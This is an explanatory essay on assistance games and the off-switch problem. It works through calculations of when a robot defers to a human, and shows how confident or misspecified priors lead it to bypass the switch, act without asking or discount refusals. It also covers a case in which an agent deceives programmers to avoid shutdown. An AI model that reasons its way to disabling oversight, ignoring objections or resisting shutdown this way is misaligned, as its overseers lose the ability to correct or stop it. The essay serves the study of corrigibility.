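# How deference in assistance games depends on a correct prior over human objectives

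## What an assistance game is and what its designer must supply

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine share the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with probabilities over the goals the person might have, revises them as it watches the person act, and scores well only if the person gets what they want. The literature calls the machine the robot, whether or not it has a body, and calls the goal the objective when it is written as a utility or reward function. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the model in 2016 as a formal statement of value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. In a companion paper, they used it to study when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off.

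### Why a fixed objective is hard to correct

People are bad at stating objectives. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of King Midas and a textbook vacuum robot whose designer rewards it each time it cleans up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely.

Such a mistake would matter much less if someone could always stop the robot and rewrite the reward. But stopping the robot lowers its score on its current objective, which gives it a reason to resist. As Stuart Russell, one of the Berkeley group, says, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This applies to any task the robot can't finish once it is switched off, even if it has no survival instinct. Learning about the mistake doesn't remove the problem. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues,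 2015) points out that an agent that maximises a function U still ranks futures by U after it learns that its programmers meant to write U*, so it gives a low rank to a future in which they install U*.

Soares and colleagues prove that the obvious repair, a reward for shutting down when someone presses the button, can be too small or too large. Suppose the robot expects 10 if it carries on working and 4 if someone presses the button and it shuts down, with an even chance of a press. Its expected score is 7. If it can mislead the programmers, cutting the chance of a press to one in ten but lowering its score for carrying on to 9, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. If the shutdown reward is 20 instead, the robot does better by provoking a press. A reward that matches what the robot could get by carrying on removes both incentives, but it leaves the robot indifferent to a press,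 with no reason to keep the button working.

What Soares and colleagues were after was broader than a working button. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they name four minimum conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
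4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Later writers often isolate a smaller problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) contrasts the four conditions with the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version, which requires only that agents shut down when someone presses the button and neither prevent nor cause the pressing. The off-switch results in the assistance-game literature belong with this smaller problem because they concern whether a robot chooses to leave a switch usable. A robot could do so and still deceive people about other things.

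### The game

In an assistance game, as proposed at Berkeley, the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, which the robot has to learn because the designer doesn't write it in. A robot that imitated someone by adopting the reward it inferred from their morning routine would try to drink coffee, whereas a robot in an assistance game gets its payoff by making coffee for the person.

Formally, the game is a tuple

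M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

S is the set of possible states of the world. Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of possible values of a parameter θ that determines what the human wants, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward both players receive. P₀ is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The game begins with a draw of a state and a θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step, both see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the reward. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

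The founding paper gives an example in which a human and then a robot make paperclips and staples. The human can make two items in any mix, and the robot can then make 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose the human makes two staples exactly when θ is below one third. A robot that sees two staples can rule out higher values, which leaves an average θ of one sixth. Ninety staples then have an expected value of 75, compared with 50 for the even mix, so the robot makes staples.

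Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and the probabilities it assigns to values of θ. The human can therefore influence a robot following such a policy only by changing the state of the world or shifting those probabilities.

The 2016 paper calls its model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), after the older technique of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that he regards CIRL as the simplest base case of a wider class of assistance games.

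### How the robot learns

The robot revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. For each objective, it multiplies the prior (the probability it gave that objective beforehand) by the likelihood (the probability that a human with that objective would have done what this human just did). It then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior. An objective with a prior of zero always has a posterior of zero, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

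*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) illustrates the rule with a block-building task that has two possible objectives. Two blocks of a four-block shape are already in place, one on top of the other. The human will place the third block and the robot the fourth. The human wants either shape A, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block scores −1. A human who wants A has one good move, which is to place the block at the side. A human who wants B can do equally well by placing it at the side or on top, and the robot assumes that such a human picks each with probability one half.

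Let the robot start with a probability of 1/4 on A, and let the human, who does want A, place a block at the side. The posterior on A is

(1/4 × 1) / (1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2) = 0.4.

The human's side move raises the robot's probability for A, but not enough for the robot to complete A. Placing the last block at the side has an expected payoff of 0.8 and placing it on top has 1.2, so the robot completes B. If the human had placed the third block on top instead, the robot would have become certain of B and also completed B. In general, a side move raises a prior of b on A to 2b/(1 + b), which stays below one half whenever b is under one third. With a prior that low, a human who wants A cannot get it, even without making any mistakes.

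Lazarski and Fernández Fisac then keep the same prior but change the robot's assumption about the human. Their second robot assumes that the human chooses moves partly to inform it, so it interprets a side move as a signal for A and a top move as a signal for B. In the limit of a fully rational human, it completes the right shape from any prior strictly between 0 and 1. This result depends on the human actually choosing moves that way. If someone who wants B places a block at the side without considering how the robot will interpret it, the robot now completes A.

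### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the model to one decision. The robot has a single candidate action, worth Uₐ to the human. The human knows Uₐ, but the robot has only a prior over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human (for example, by disabling the off switch). It can propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off. If the action never happens, the outcome is worth 0.

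| Robot's move | Payoff if the human chooses "off" | Payoff if the human chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | Uₐ | Uₐ |
| Propose and wait | 0 | Uₐ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human's choice matters only in the middle row. Proposing and waiting counts as deferring, and the incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected payoff of waiting minus the expected payoff of the better of the other two moves.

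In this table, a robot with a fixed objective is one that is certain of Uₐ. If it puts Uₐ at 10 and expects the human to press the switch by mistake one time in twenty, waiting is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 10, so it bypasses the human. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise describes human override as harmful to any agent that treats its goal as settled, but grants that override can be beneficial to an agent that is uncertain of its goal, because a press of the switch is then evidence that the action was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is strictly positive if the human never errs and the robot gives some probability to Uₐ being positive and some to it being negative.

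Real people do err, so the robot needs some account of how. The usual one is noisy rationality, in which better actions are more likely but no action is certain. For the off switch, the probability that the human lets the action go ahead is

1 / (1 + exp(−Uₐ/β)),

where β measures how error-prone the human is. As β approaches 0 the human approves every good action and stops every bad one. With β = 1, an action worth 2 gets approval 88% of the time and an action worth 0.2 only 55% of the time, so mistakes cluster where little is at stake. With β = 4 the action worth 2 gets approval just 62% of the time, and as β grows without limit the decision turns into a coin toss that carries no information about Uₐ.

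The same idea extends to the full game, where the human chooses each action with a probability that rises with its long-run value. The solution method in the first CIRL paper assumed a human who always picks the best action. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed that to any human whose choice probabilities depend on those values. (They write β the other way up, so that a higher number means a more rational human.)

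### What is left for the designer

The designer of such a robot must supply four inputs in place of the objective itself. The first is the hypothesis set, which Θ and R together define and which contains all the objectives the robot can consider. The second is a prior over that set. The third is a human model, the rule that turns each possible objective into probabilities of human actions. The fourth, which is easy to miss because it is part of the game's rules, is a set of assumptions about who knows what. These are that the human knows θ from the start, that both players know the prior, that each sees what the other does, and, in the off-switch game, that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about Uₐ.

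*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), the largest worked case, illustrates how much work this takes. It trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The hypothesis set contained every arrangement of ten block types (including air) on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, which gave more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The reward counted how many block changes separated the current structure from the goal, and a dataset of houses served as the prior.

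The human model took more work. Two candidates that learned only to maximise the reward predicted real players poorly, finishing about 96% of a house in five minutes when people finished 42%. Laidlaw and colleagues settled on a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded episodes from five people. Participants rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for one trained only to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. This is good evidence that designers can supply the inputs when a person wants a particular house, but it isn't evidence about deference, since no player in this game could switch the assistant off. For chatbots, the same team only sketch an approach that uses a collection of written task descriptions as the goals, one language model to play the human and another to judge success.

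Outside a game, a prior is harder to obtain. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a company with many users could fit one to data, and that a worst-case safety analysis should consider as broad a set of objectives as possible. He also said that much of the work on assistance games lacked a rigorous way to develop priors. The assumptions about knowledge can also fail. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Lawrence Chan and colleagues modeled a human who learns their own preferences by trying things out. They found that a robot that ignores this learning can leave the human worse off than having no robot at all.

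Soares and colleagues had objected to uncertainty as a solution before the off-switch game existed. Their deliberately crude example is a robot told to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and left to learn what satisfies them. Because it is uncertain, it will study whether opiates or stimulants work better. It will also resist anyone who tries to turn it off to stop the drugging, because the programmers gave it a wrong account of what counts as satisfaction, and nothing a protester does is evidence against that account. The designer of an assistance game can make the same kind of error in the hypothesis set, the prior, the human model and the assumptions about knowledge. Whether the designer is better off than someone who writes the objective directly depends on how wrong each of these can be before the robot stops deferring, and on whether getting them that nearly right is easier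 than getting the objective right.

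## Calculating when the robot defers and how confident it may be

In the off-switch game, the robot's prior and its model of the human together determine whether it defers. A short calculation gives the human error rate above which the robot stops deferring, and this rate is very low when the robot is confident.

### The incentive to defer

Write U for what the action is worth to the human, E for an average taken over the robot's prior, and π(U) for the chance that the human allows an action worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U], acting at once E[U] and switching off 0, so the incentive to defer is

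Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Δ is positive only if waiting is better in expectation than both acting at once and switching off. Compared with acting at once, waiting changes the outcome only when the human stops the action. The change in value is then −U, so the expected gain from waiting is E[−U(1 − π(U))]. Compared with switching off, the expected gain is E[π(U)U]. Δ is the smaller of these two gains.

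The robot can gain by waiting only if π varies with U. If the human pressed the switch with the same probability whatever the action was worth, π would be a constant p and waiting would be worth pE[U]. That lies between 0 and E[U], so it can never exceed the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to lightning, which a robot has no reason to stay exposed to.

Now suppose the human is rational, allowing the action when U is at least 0 and stopping it otherwise. Let G be the expected gain from acting, which is the average of U with every harmful case counted as 0. Let L be the expected loss, which is the average size of the harm with every good case counted as 0. Acting at once is then worth G − L. Waiting is worth G, because a rational human lets every gain through and blocks every loss. Waiting beats acting by L and beats switching off by G, so

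Δ = min{G, L}.

Neither G nor L can be negative, so Δ ≥ 0. If the prior gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being harmful, G and L are both positive and the robot strictly prefers to wait. This holds however the probability is divided, even if the robot is 99.9% sure the action is good.

If the robot is instead certain that U = u, and the human would allow the action with probability p, then Δ = pu − max{u, 0}. This equals −(1 − p)u for a good action and pu for a harmful one. (The published equation swaps these two cases.) Neither expression can exceed zero, and each reaches zero only if the human is sure to make the right choice. A robot that is certain of U therefore defers only to a rational human, and even then it is indifferent, because it has nothing to learn from the human.

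### How quickly confidence shrinks the incentive

A strict preference can still be a tiny one. Let the robot's prior be a normal distribution with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ, and let the human be rational. The expected loss L is smaller than G here, so Δ = L, which for a normal prior is

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative probability.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Robot's probability that the action is harmful | Δ |
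|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 divides the incentive by about 20. Halving it again to 0.25 divides the incentive by a further factor of more than 2,000, because the harmful cases are then far out in the tail of the normal distribution, where the curve falls steeply.

This is not a problem if the robot's confidence is justified, since a robot that is right 99.997% of the time gains almost nothing by asking. But Δ is also the only margin for whatever the theorem leaves out, most obviously human error.

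### Asking someone who makes mistakes

For a normal prior, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the incentive into a part that favours asking and a part that counts against it. They use a standard identity for normal distributions, E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)], where π′ is the slope of π, that is, how fast the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. Subtracting the value of the best alternative leaves

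Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(correction).

A correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess, either a veto of an action the robot expected to be good or an approval of one it expected to be bad. |μ| Pr(correction) would be the expected loss from corrections if they were independent of U. σ²E[π′(U)] is the expected gain from their dependence on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty (σ²) and the human's sensitivity to U (π′). If the slope is negative on average, so that the human tends to block the better actions, the robot never defers. If μ is 0, the expected loss is zero, and the robot gains by deferring to anyone whose approval rises even slightly with U.

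Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which they say should not show the child a big red off switch. Suppose driving on has a mean value of 1 and the car is fairly sure of that, with σ = 0.25. Suppose also that the toddler follows the noisy-rationality rule with β = 4, which makes the choice close to random. The toddler would stop the car 44% of the time, so corrections would lower the expected value by 0.44, while the information in them would raise it by only 0.004. Δ is about −0.43, and the car drives on. Making the car much less sure, with σ = 1, raises Δ only to −0.38. If that less certain car carries an attentive adult instead, with β = 0.25, the information adds 0.24 and corrections subtract 0.18, so the car leaves the switch in reach.

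Few people would object to what the car does with the toddler, but the same calculation applies whenever a robot is confident and models its user as fallible.

### The hotel and the error threshold

Stuart Russell has a simpler example, in which an AI assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks and Alice decides rationally, there is a 60% chance that she accepts a booking worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

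Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) shifts the range to between −10 and 90, which makes Rob 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks. Neth then lets Alice's answer be misleading with the same small probability ε whether or not she would like the hotel. If ε is above about 1.2%, Rob books without asking.

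The threshold for any prior follows from G and L. If the human errs at rate ε on good and harmful actions alike, waiting collects a share 1 − ε of the gains and lets through a share ε of the losses. It beats acting when

(1 − ε)G − εL > G − L, which simplifies to ε < L/(G + L).

| Rob's prior | G | L | Δ if Alice never errs | Error rate at which Rob stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 8 | 31% |
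| −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |

If the robot expects the action to do more harm than good, its alternative is to switch off, and G replaces L in the numerator. The threshold is highest, at one half, when G and L are equal, so the robot will then ask anyone who is right more than half the time. For the normal priors above, the threshold is 7% at a standard deviation of 1 and 0.4% at 0.5. At 0.25, the robot stops asking if it expects the human to make more than about one mistake in 560,000 decisions.

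Neth argues that for any error rate above zero, there is a level of confidence at which the robot stops asking, so the problem remains even if 1.2% is too high an estimate for Alice. The formula gives the same result, since L can be arbitrarily small. He also lists reasons to expect errors. A noisy channel may turn a yes into a no, which might be fixable, but people also lie about what they want, deceive themselves about it, and send misleading signals for strategic reasons. A designer could try to build a robot that assigns zero probability to these errors, but that robot would have a poor model of people. Neth thinks this would handicap it badly in tasks such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and that nobody would trust it with critical work.

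### When the confident prior is wrong

If Rob has good grounds for 90% confidence and Alice misspeaks one time in twenty, booking without asking serves her better on average. A referee made this point to Neth, who agrees that the reasoning is acceptable if the prior is. He worries about a robot that reasons the same way from a bad prior.

Suppose Rob's prior runs from −10 to 90, but the customers Rob serves value the hotel at −40 to 60. They answer wrongly 5% of the time, and Rob knows this. Rob calculates that asking is worth 0.95 × 40.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 38.45, against 40 for booking, so Rob books for everyone without asking. As a result, four in ten customers get a hotel they didn't want. The real average payoff is 10, whereas asking would have earned 0.95 × 18 − 0.05 × 8 = 16.7.

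An objection from a customer would not help either, because the prior that stopped Rob from asking would also lead Rob to discount it. Rob would estimate a 32% chance that a customer who said no likes the hotel, and would still value the booking at about 11. Among the real customers, that chance is 7%, and a booking after a no is worth about −16.

With a correct prior and the same 5% error rate, Rob would have asked, since the threshold would have been 31%. And with the wrong prior but complete trust in the customers' answers, Rob would also have asked, and they would have vetoed the bad bookings. Rob ignores them because a wrong prior meets an ordinary allowance for human error. This matters for what the off-switch theorem can promise. With a rational human the details of the prior hardly matter, so long as it leaves some probability on both sides of zero. Once the robot allows for mistakes,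 the details decide whether it defers at all, and the designer again has to get right something about what people want. (The allowance for error can be wrong as well, which is a problem for the human model.)

How often this would happen in practice is harder to say. Neth concedes that a robot might defer in nearly all cases, but he replies that a single failure could be catastrophic if the action can't be undone. He borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. He also sees no good reason to think failures would be rare, given how common misleading signals are. This argument shows only that failures aren't guaranteed to be rare, and it doesn't estimate how often they would occur. The thresholds do suggest that failures should come from very confident robots, but an overseer can't tell from a robot's confidence whether its prior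 was right.

### Why listening is not deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their proof as "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information". The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version of that theorem in 1967. Suppose an agent can choose an action f now, or first observe some free evidence e and then choose. Good proved that

Σ p(e) max E[f | e] ≥ max E[f],

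where the sum runs over everything the agent might observe and each maximum runs over the available actions. The reason is simple. The agent could always ignore the evidence and do what it would have done anyway, which on average is worth just what it is worth now. Any change of plan that the evidence prompts must look like an improvement at the time.

Neth points out that an agent in Good's theorem keeps all its options after it observes the evidence, while a robot that defers gives one up, because it can't book the hotel after Alice says no. With Rob's confident prior and an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.68. Listening first and then choosing is worth 40, the same as booking outright, because Rob would book whatever Alice answered. So Rob satisfies Good's theorem and doesn't mind hearing from Alice, but he doesn't defer to her.

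A robot confident enough to bypass Alice would also overrule her if it asked and she said no. After a no, the robot weighs the gains she rejected by mistake, εG, against the losses she rightly avoided, (1 − ε)L. It prefers to go ahead once ε exceeds L/(G + L), which is the same threshold at which it stops deferring.

Neth's other argument is that some agents would not want to listen. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three conditions for Good's theorem: the agent's acts must not influence which state of the world is true, its choices must be consistent over time, and its prior must be mathematically well behaved. Neth concentrates on two further assumptions, that the agent is certain it will update its probabilities correctly and that it maximises expected utility.

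Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives an example of self-doubt. Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. She can decline to bet, stake 1 to win 1, or stake 10 to win 2. Seeing the first toss should raise her probability that the second will match it to 2/3, which makes the small bet worth 1/3 and the large one −2. But Ann suspects that she might overreact and become more than 90% sure of a match, in which case she would take the large bet. If she gives this a probability of q, looking at the first toss is worth (1 − q)/3 − 2q. This is negative when q exceeds 1/7, so by her own estimate she does better not to look, even if she would never actually overreact.

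Neth expects advanced AI systems to have such suspicions. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine can at best approximate it. A machine that knows it is a physical object also knows that it can malfunction.

Aversion to risk can have a similar effect. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use philosopher Lara Buchak's decision rule, which starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Squaring the probability makes the agent risk-averse. Suppose this agent is offered either a sure $1,000 or a lottery with 100 tickets, of which one pays nothing, ten pay $2,000 and the other 89 pay $1,000. The lottery scores 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990, so the agent takes the sure $1,000. But if it first learned that its ticket was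 among the eleven that don't pay $1,000, the lottery would score about 1,650 and the agent would switch. The agent can foresee that finding out whether its ticket is one of the eleven would give it the same payoffs as choosing the lottery, so it prefers not to find out.

I think a defender could say that these two cases count less against the off-switch game itself than they seem to, because both require an agent that chooses again after the evidence arrives.

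In the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote it, the human's decision takes effect automatically, so the robot has no updating to get wrong. If the human never errs, waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. That is at least as good as either alternative in every case, so no attitude to risk gives the robot a reason not to wait. Neth accepts in a footnote that the argument's force depends on whether the human's answer takes effect automatically.

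Risk aversion can even favour deference. If we apply the squared rule to Rob's prior of −10 to 90, the error rate at which Rob stops asking rises from 1.2% to about 2%, because a veto protects against the outcomes that a cautious robot weighs most heavily. Self-doubt and risk aversion matter more for a robot that asks for advice but keeps the final decision, as many real assistants would.

### What extra uncertainty costs

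Making the robot less confident can increase its incentive to defer but reduce the value it produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate a designer who knows how customers' values are distributed and whose robot gets a noisy reading of each customer's value. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by telling it that the readings are noisier than they are. As the robot's standard deviation grows, Δ keeps rising, but the value the robot produces peaks where its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian posterior, then falls. The fall is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

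A simple case shows why the number of actions matters. Suppose a robot chooses one of ten options whose values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A robot that knows nothing about the values has to propose an option at random. Its incentive to defer is 0.40, and with a perfect human veto its proposal is also worth 0.40 on average. The best of the ten is worth 1.54 on average, and a robot that knew the values would pick it and have no incentive to defer. With a hundred options, the best is worth 2.51 on average, but the random proposal is still worth 0.40 because the veto only blocks bad proposals and doesn't help the robot find better ones.

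In the hotel example, where Rob has only one option, making him always ask loses 40 − 38.45 = 1.55 per booking if his confident prior is correct and Alice errs 5% of the time. If customers' values actually range from −40 to 60, always asking gains 6.7. A designer who gives the second possibility a probability above 19% should want Rob to ask. Rob would choose to ask without being made to if the designer put that probability into his prior, as a mixture of the two ranges. This uncertainty only gives Rob a doubt that the designer already has, so it isn't a handicap added for safety, and it doesn't protect against errors that the designer hasn't thought of.

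### Other priors and other kinds of error

The normal prior and the noisy-rationality rule are convenient but not especially realistic. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) tried to do without them in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They treat a fallible human as a perfectly rational player whose utility function is sometimes reversed at random, so a mistake becomes a correct choice for the wrong goal. The robot's decision then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if harmful, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case.

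In terms of G and L, let a be the chance that the human vetoes a good action and b the chance that they approve a harmful one. The robot prefers waiting to acting when

aG < (1 − b)L.

When a = b, this reduces to the threshold L/(G + L). Separating a and b shows that a confident robot defers more readily to a careless overseer than to an overcautious one, a difference that a single error rate can't show. Suppose Rob has the same confident prior as before. If Alice accepts every good hotel and also half of the bad ones, Rob still asks, because she never rejects a good hotel and sometimes prevents a loss. If she rejects every bad hotel but also 2% of the good ones, the mistaken rejections lose 0.81 and the prevented losses are worth only 0.5, so Rob acts without asking her.

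The five numbers are not quite enough for every pattern of human error, although Wängberg and colleagues present them that way. The calculation multiplies the chance of an error by the average stakes, which is valid only if errors are equally likely at high and low stakes. Under noisy rationality, errors are more likely when the stakes are low. If Alice follows that rule with β = 6 on the hotel scale, then by Rob's prior she makes the wrong choice in about 7% of cases, rejecting 5% of the good hotels and accepting 31% of the bad ones. Putting those rates into the inequality gives Rob an incentive of about −1.5, so Rob should book without asking. The exact calculation from the definition of Δ gives about +0.08, so Rob should ask. The results differ because most of Alice's mistakes concern hotels that she barely likes or barely dislikes, where a wrong choice does little harm.

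The inequality becomes exact if a is the share of the expected gain that the human gives up and b is the share of the expected loss that they fail to prevent. Here a is 0.7% and b is 25%. So the overall error rate, which a designer could most easily measure, doesn't determine whether a robot will defer. Neth's 1.2% holds for errors that occur regardless of the stakes, such as garbled messages, and an assistant can tolerate far more errors over trivial choices.

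Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that a human who sometimes minimises their own utility is an odd model of a fallible person, and that the robot in that model never learns anyone's preferences. In their version, the human first sends a message consisting of choices between pairs of options. The robot uses these choices to estimate the human's utility function, with a range of uncertainty. It then compares a new option with the status quo and either adopts the new option, keeps the status quo, or lets the human decide.

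| | Robot certain of the utility function | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Depends on the amounts |

These results match the earlier theorems and extend them to a robot that learns from data. Benavoli and colleagues add that if communicating lowers the payoff at all, the tie in the top left breaks, and a robot that is certain bypasses even a perfect human. They also prove that the human does best by sending an honest message, because the robot is trying to maximise the human's payoff. However, a human who knew in advance that they were about to choose wrongly could gain, in a single round, by misleading the robot into agreeing with that choice.

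Benavoli and colleagues tested the result in 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn utility function and 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. This adds little to the proof, because a robot that treats its best estimate as the truth is the certain robot of the earlier theorem. Three other robots tracked their uncertainty with methods of differing accuracy, and all three deferred in some cases and made broadly similar decisions. The more useful finding is therefore that a rough estimate of uncertainty did nearly as well as a careful one. The researchers conclude that designers should not estimate human utilities with models that give only a point prediction, as a standard neural network does.

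Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), adds that competing aims can make a person's choices look like errors when they aren't. Such a person may have no preference between two options because each is better in a way the other can't make up for. If forced to choose, they may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes a single ranking will mistake this for unreliability and have less reason to defer to them.

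In the signalling game, both players know the prior from which the human's utility function is drawn. Benavoli and colleagues say this is unlikely in real applications, and they leave open how their results depend on the prior. They also ask whether designers could use what they know about people to build priors that favour deferring, particularly where the stakes are high.

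## Choosing which human objectives the robot considers possible

A prior can give the robot a reason to defer only if the objectives the robot considers possible include some under which its plan is harmful. Any objective left out has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

### Why protest doesn't help

Suppose Rob's designer described hotels by price, location and comfort, and every objective in Rob's set makes a certain hotel worth between 10 and 90 to Alice, with an average of 50. Alice uses a wheelchair and the hotel has only stairs, so the booking is actually worth −40 to her. Rob allows a 5% chance that any answer of hers is a mistake. When she says no, that answer has a likelihood of 5% under every objective in the set, so the probabilities don't move. After twenty refusals Rob still values the booking at 50, and he puts all twenty down to error. (If Rob assumed that Alice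 never errs, a refusal would be impossible under every objective, and Bayes' rule would have him divide zero by zero.)

Suppose Rob also considers one objective under which the booking is worth −40, and gives it a prior of 1%. If Alice's mistakes are independent, her first refusal raises that objective's probability to 16% and her second raises it to 78%. Rob's estimate of the booking's value falls from 49 to 35.5 and then to about −21, so he stops after the second refusal.

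That helps only if Alice can object before Rob books. By the threshold L/(G + L), if Rob gives the bad case a 1% prior, he asks first only if he expects Alice to err less than 0.8% of the time. At the 5% error rate he assumes, he asks first only if that prior is at least about 6%. So a designer has to both think of the objective and give it enough weight.

### Orders that no objective in the set explains

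*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders and decides whether to follow each one. Each action a has numerical features φ(a), and its value to the human is their weighted sum θ·φ(a). Only the human knows the weights θ, so the robot estimates them from the orders so far and takes the action that is best under its estimate.

They use two measures. Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the human ordered. The autonomy advantage is the average of

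R(robot's action) − R(ordered action),

where R is the value to the human. A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can beat it only by sometimes disobeying. With a correct model, disobedience pays. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on the average θ of its posterior never does worse in expectation than an obedient one, and that the two behave identically only if the human never errs.

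A wrong model of human objectives can change which orders the robot follows. An order is undominated if it is the best action under at least one objective θ in the robot's hypothesis set. The robot never follows an order that fails this test, because it takes the action that is best under its estimate of θ, and that estimate is in the set.

One example has three actions with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If s is the sum of the two feature weights, the actions are worth −s, 0 and s. The third is best when s is positive, and the first is best when s is negative. All three tie when s is zero, so the middle action is never strictly best.

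For example, suppose the three actions are selling some shares, holding them and buying more. Holding is worth zero, the same as switching the robot off. Suppose also that s is 2, but each trade carries a fee of 5 that the robot's features leave out. Buying is then worth −3 and selling −7, so the human orders the robot to hold. The robot assigns a probability of 80% to s = 2 and 20% to s = −2. With noisy rationality and β = 2, an order to hold has a likelihood of 24% in both cases. The robot therefore learns nothing about s from the order, however often the human repeats it. It still calculates the expected value of buying as 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so it buys.

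The lemma has one gap, which concerns robots that average over a small set of objectives. Suppose a robot considers only two objectives, and three routes score 10, 6 and 0 under the first and 0, 6 and 10 under the second. If the objectives are equally likely, the routes average 5, 6 and 5. The robot will accept an order to take the second route, although neither objective ranks it first. Averaging can't produce this result in the model of Milli and colleagues, because its set of objectives contains every possible list of weights, including every average.

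### Too few features and too many

To measure the damage, Milli and colleagues simulated a human whose objective weighed ten features, with ten actions available per round. They drew the weights and features from standard normal distributions and set β = 2. Their robot had no prior and used the maximum-likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the orders so far most probable. With this estimate, the robot takes the same actions whatever noise level the designer assumes. The researchers then gave the robot too few features or added irrelevant ones.

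A robot whose model was missing features obeyed less than it would have with the correct model, and its autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning the human would have done better with a robot that followed every order. Extra features made the robot obey more than it would have with the correct model. Its autonomy advantage stayed positive and still approached the maximum, because the weights it considered possible included the true ones, with zeros for the irrelevant features.

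Geometry explains part of the difference. Each action can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its features. An action can be strictly best under some weights θ only if its point is a corner of the smallest convex shape containing all the points. With a single feature, the points lie on a line, so only two of the ten actions are corners, and the robot will never follow an order to take any of the other eight. With nine or more features, ten randomly drawn points are all corners, so every action the human might order is best under some θ.

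Missing features also limit how well the robot can do, even after it has learned everything it can. In this simulation, a robot that knew the exact weights of five of the ten features and ignored the rest would earn about 70% of the value of the best choices. Whether this is better than obedience depends on how much value is lost to the human's mistakes, since obeying a human who never errs would earn 100%.

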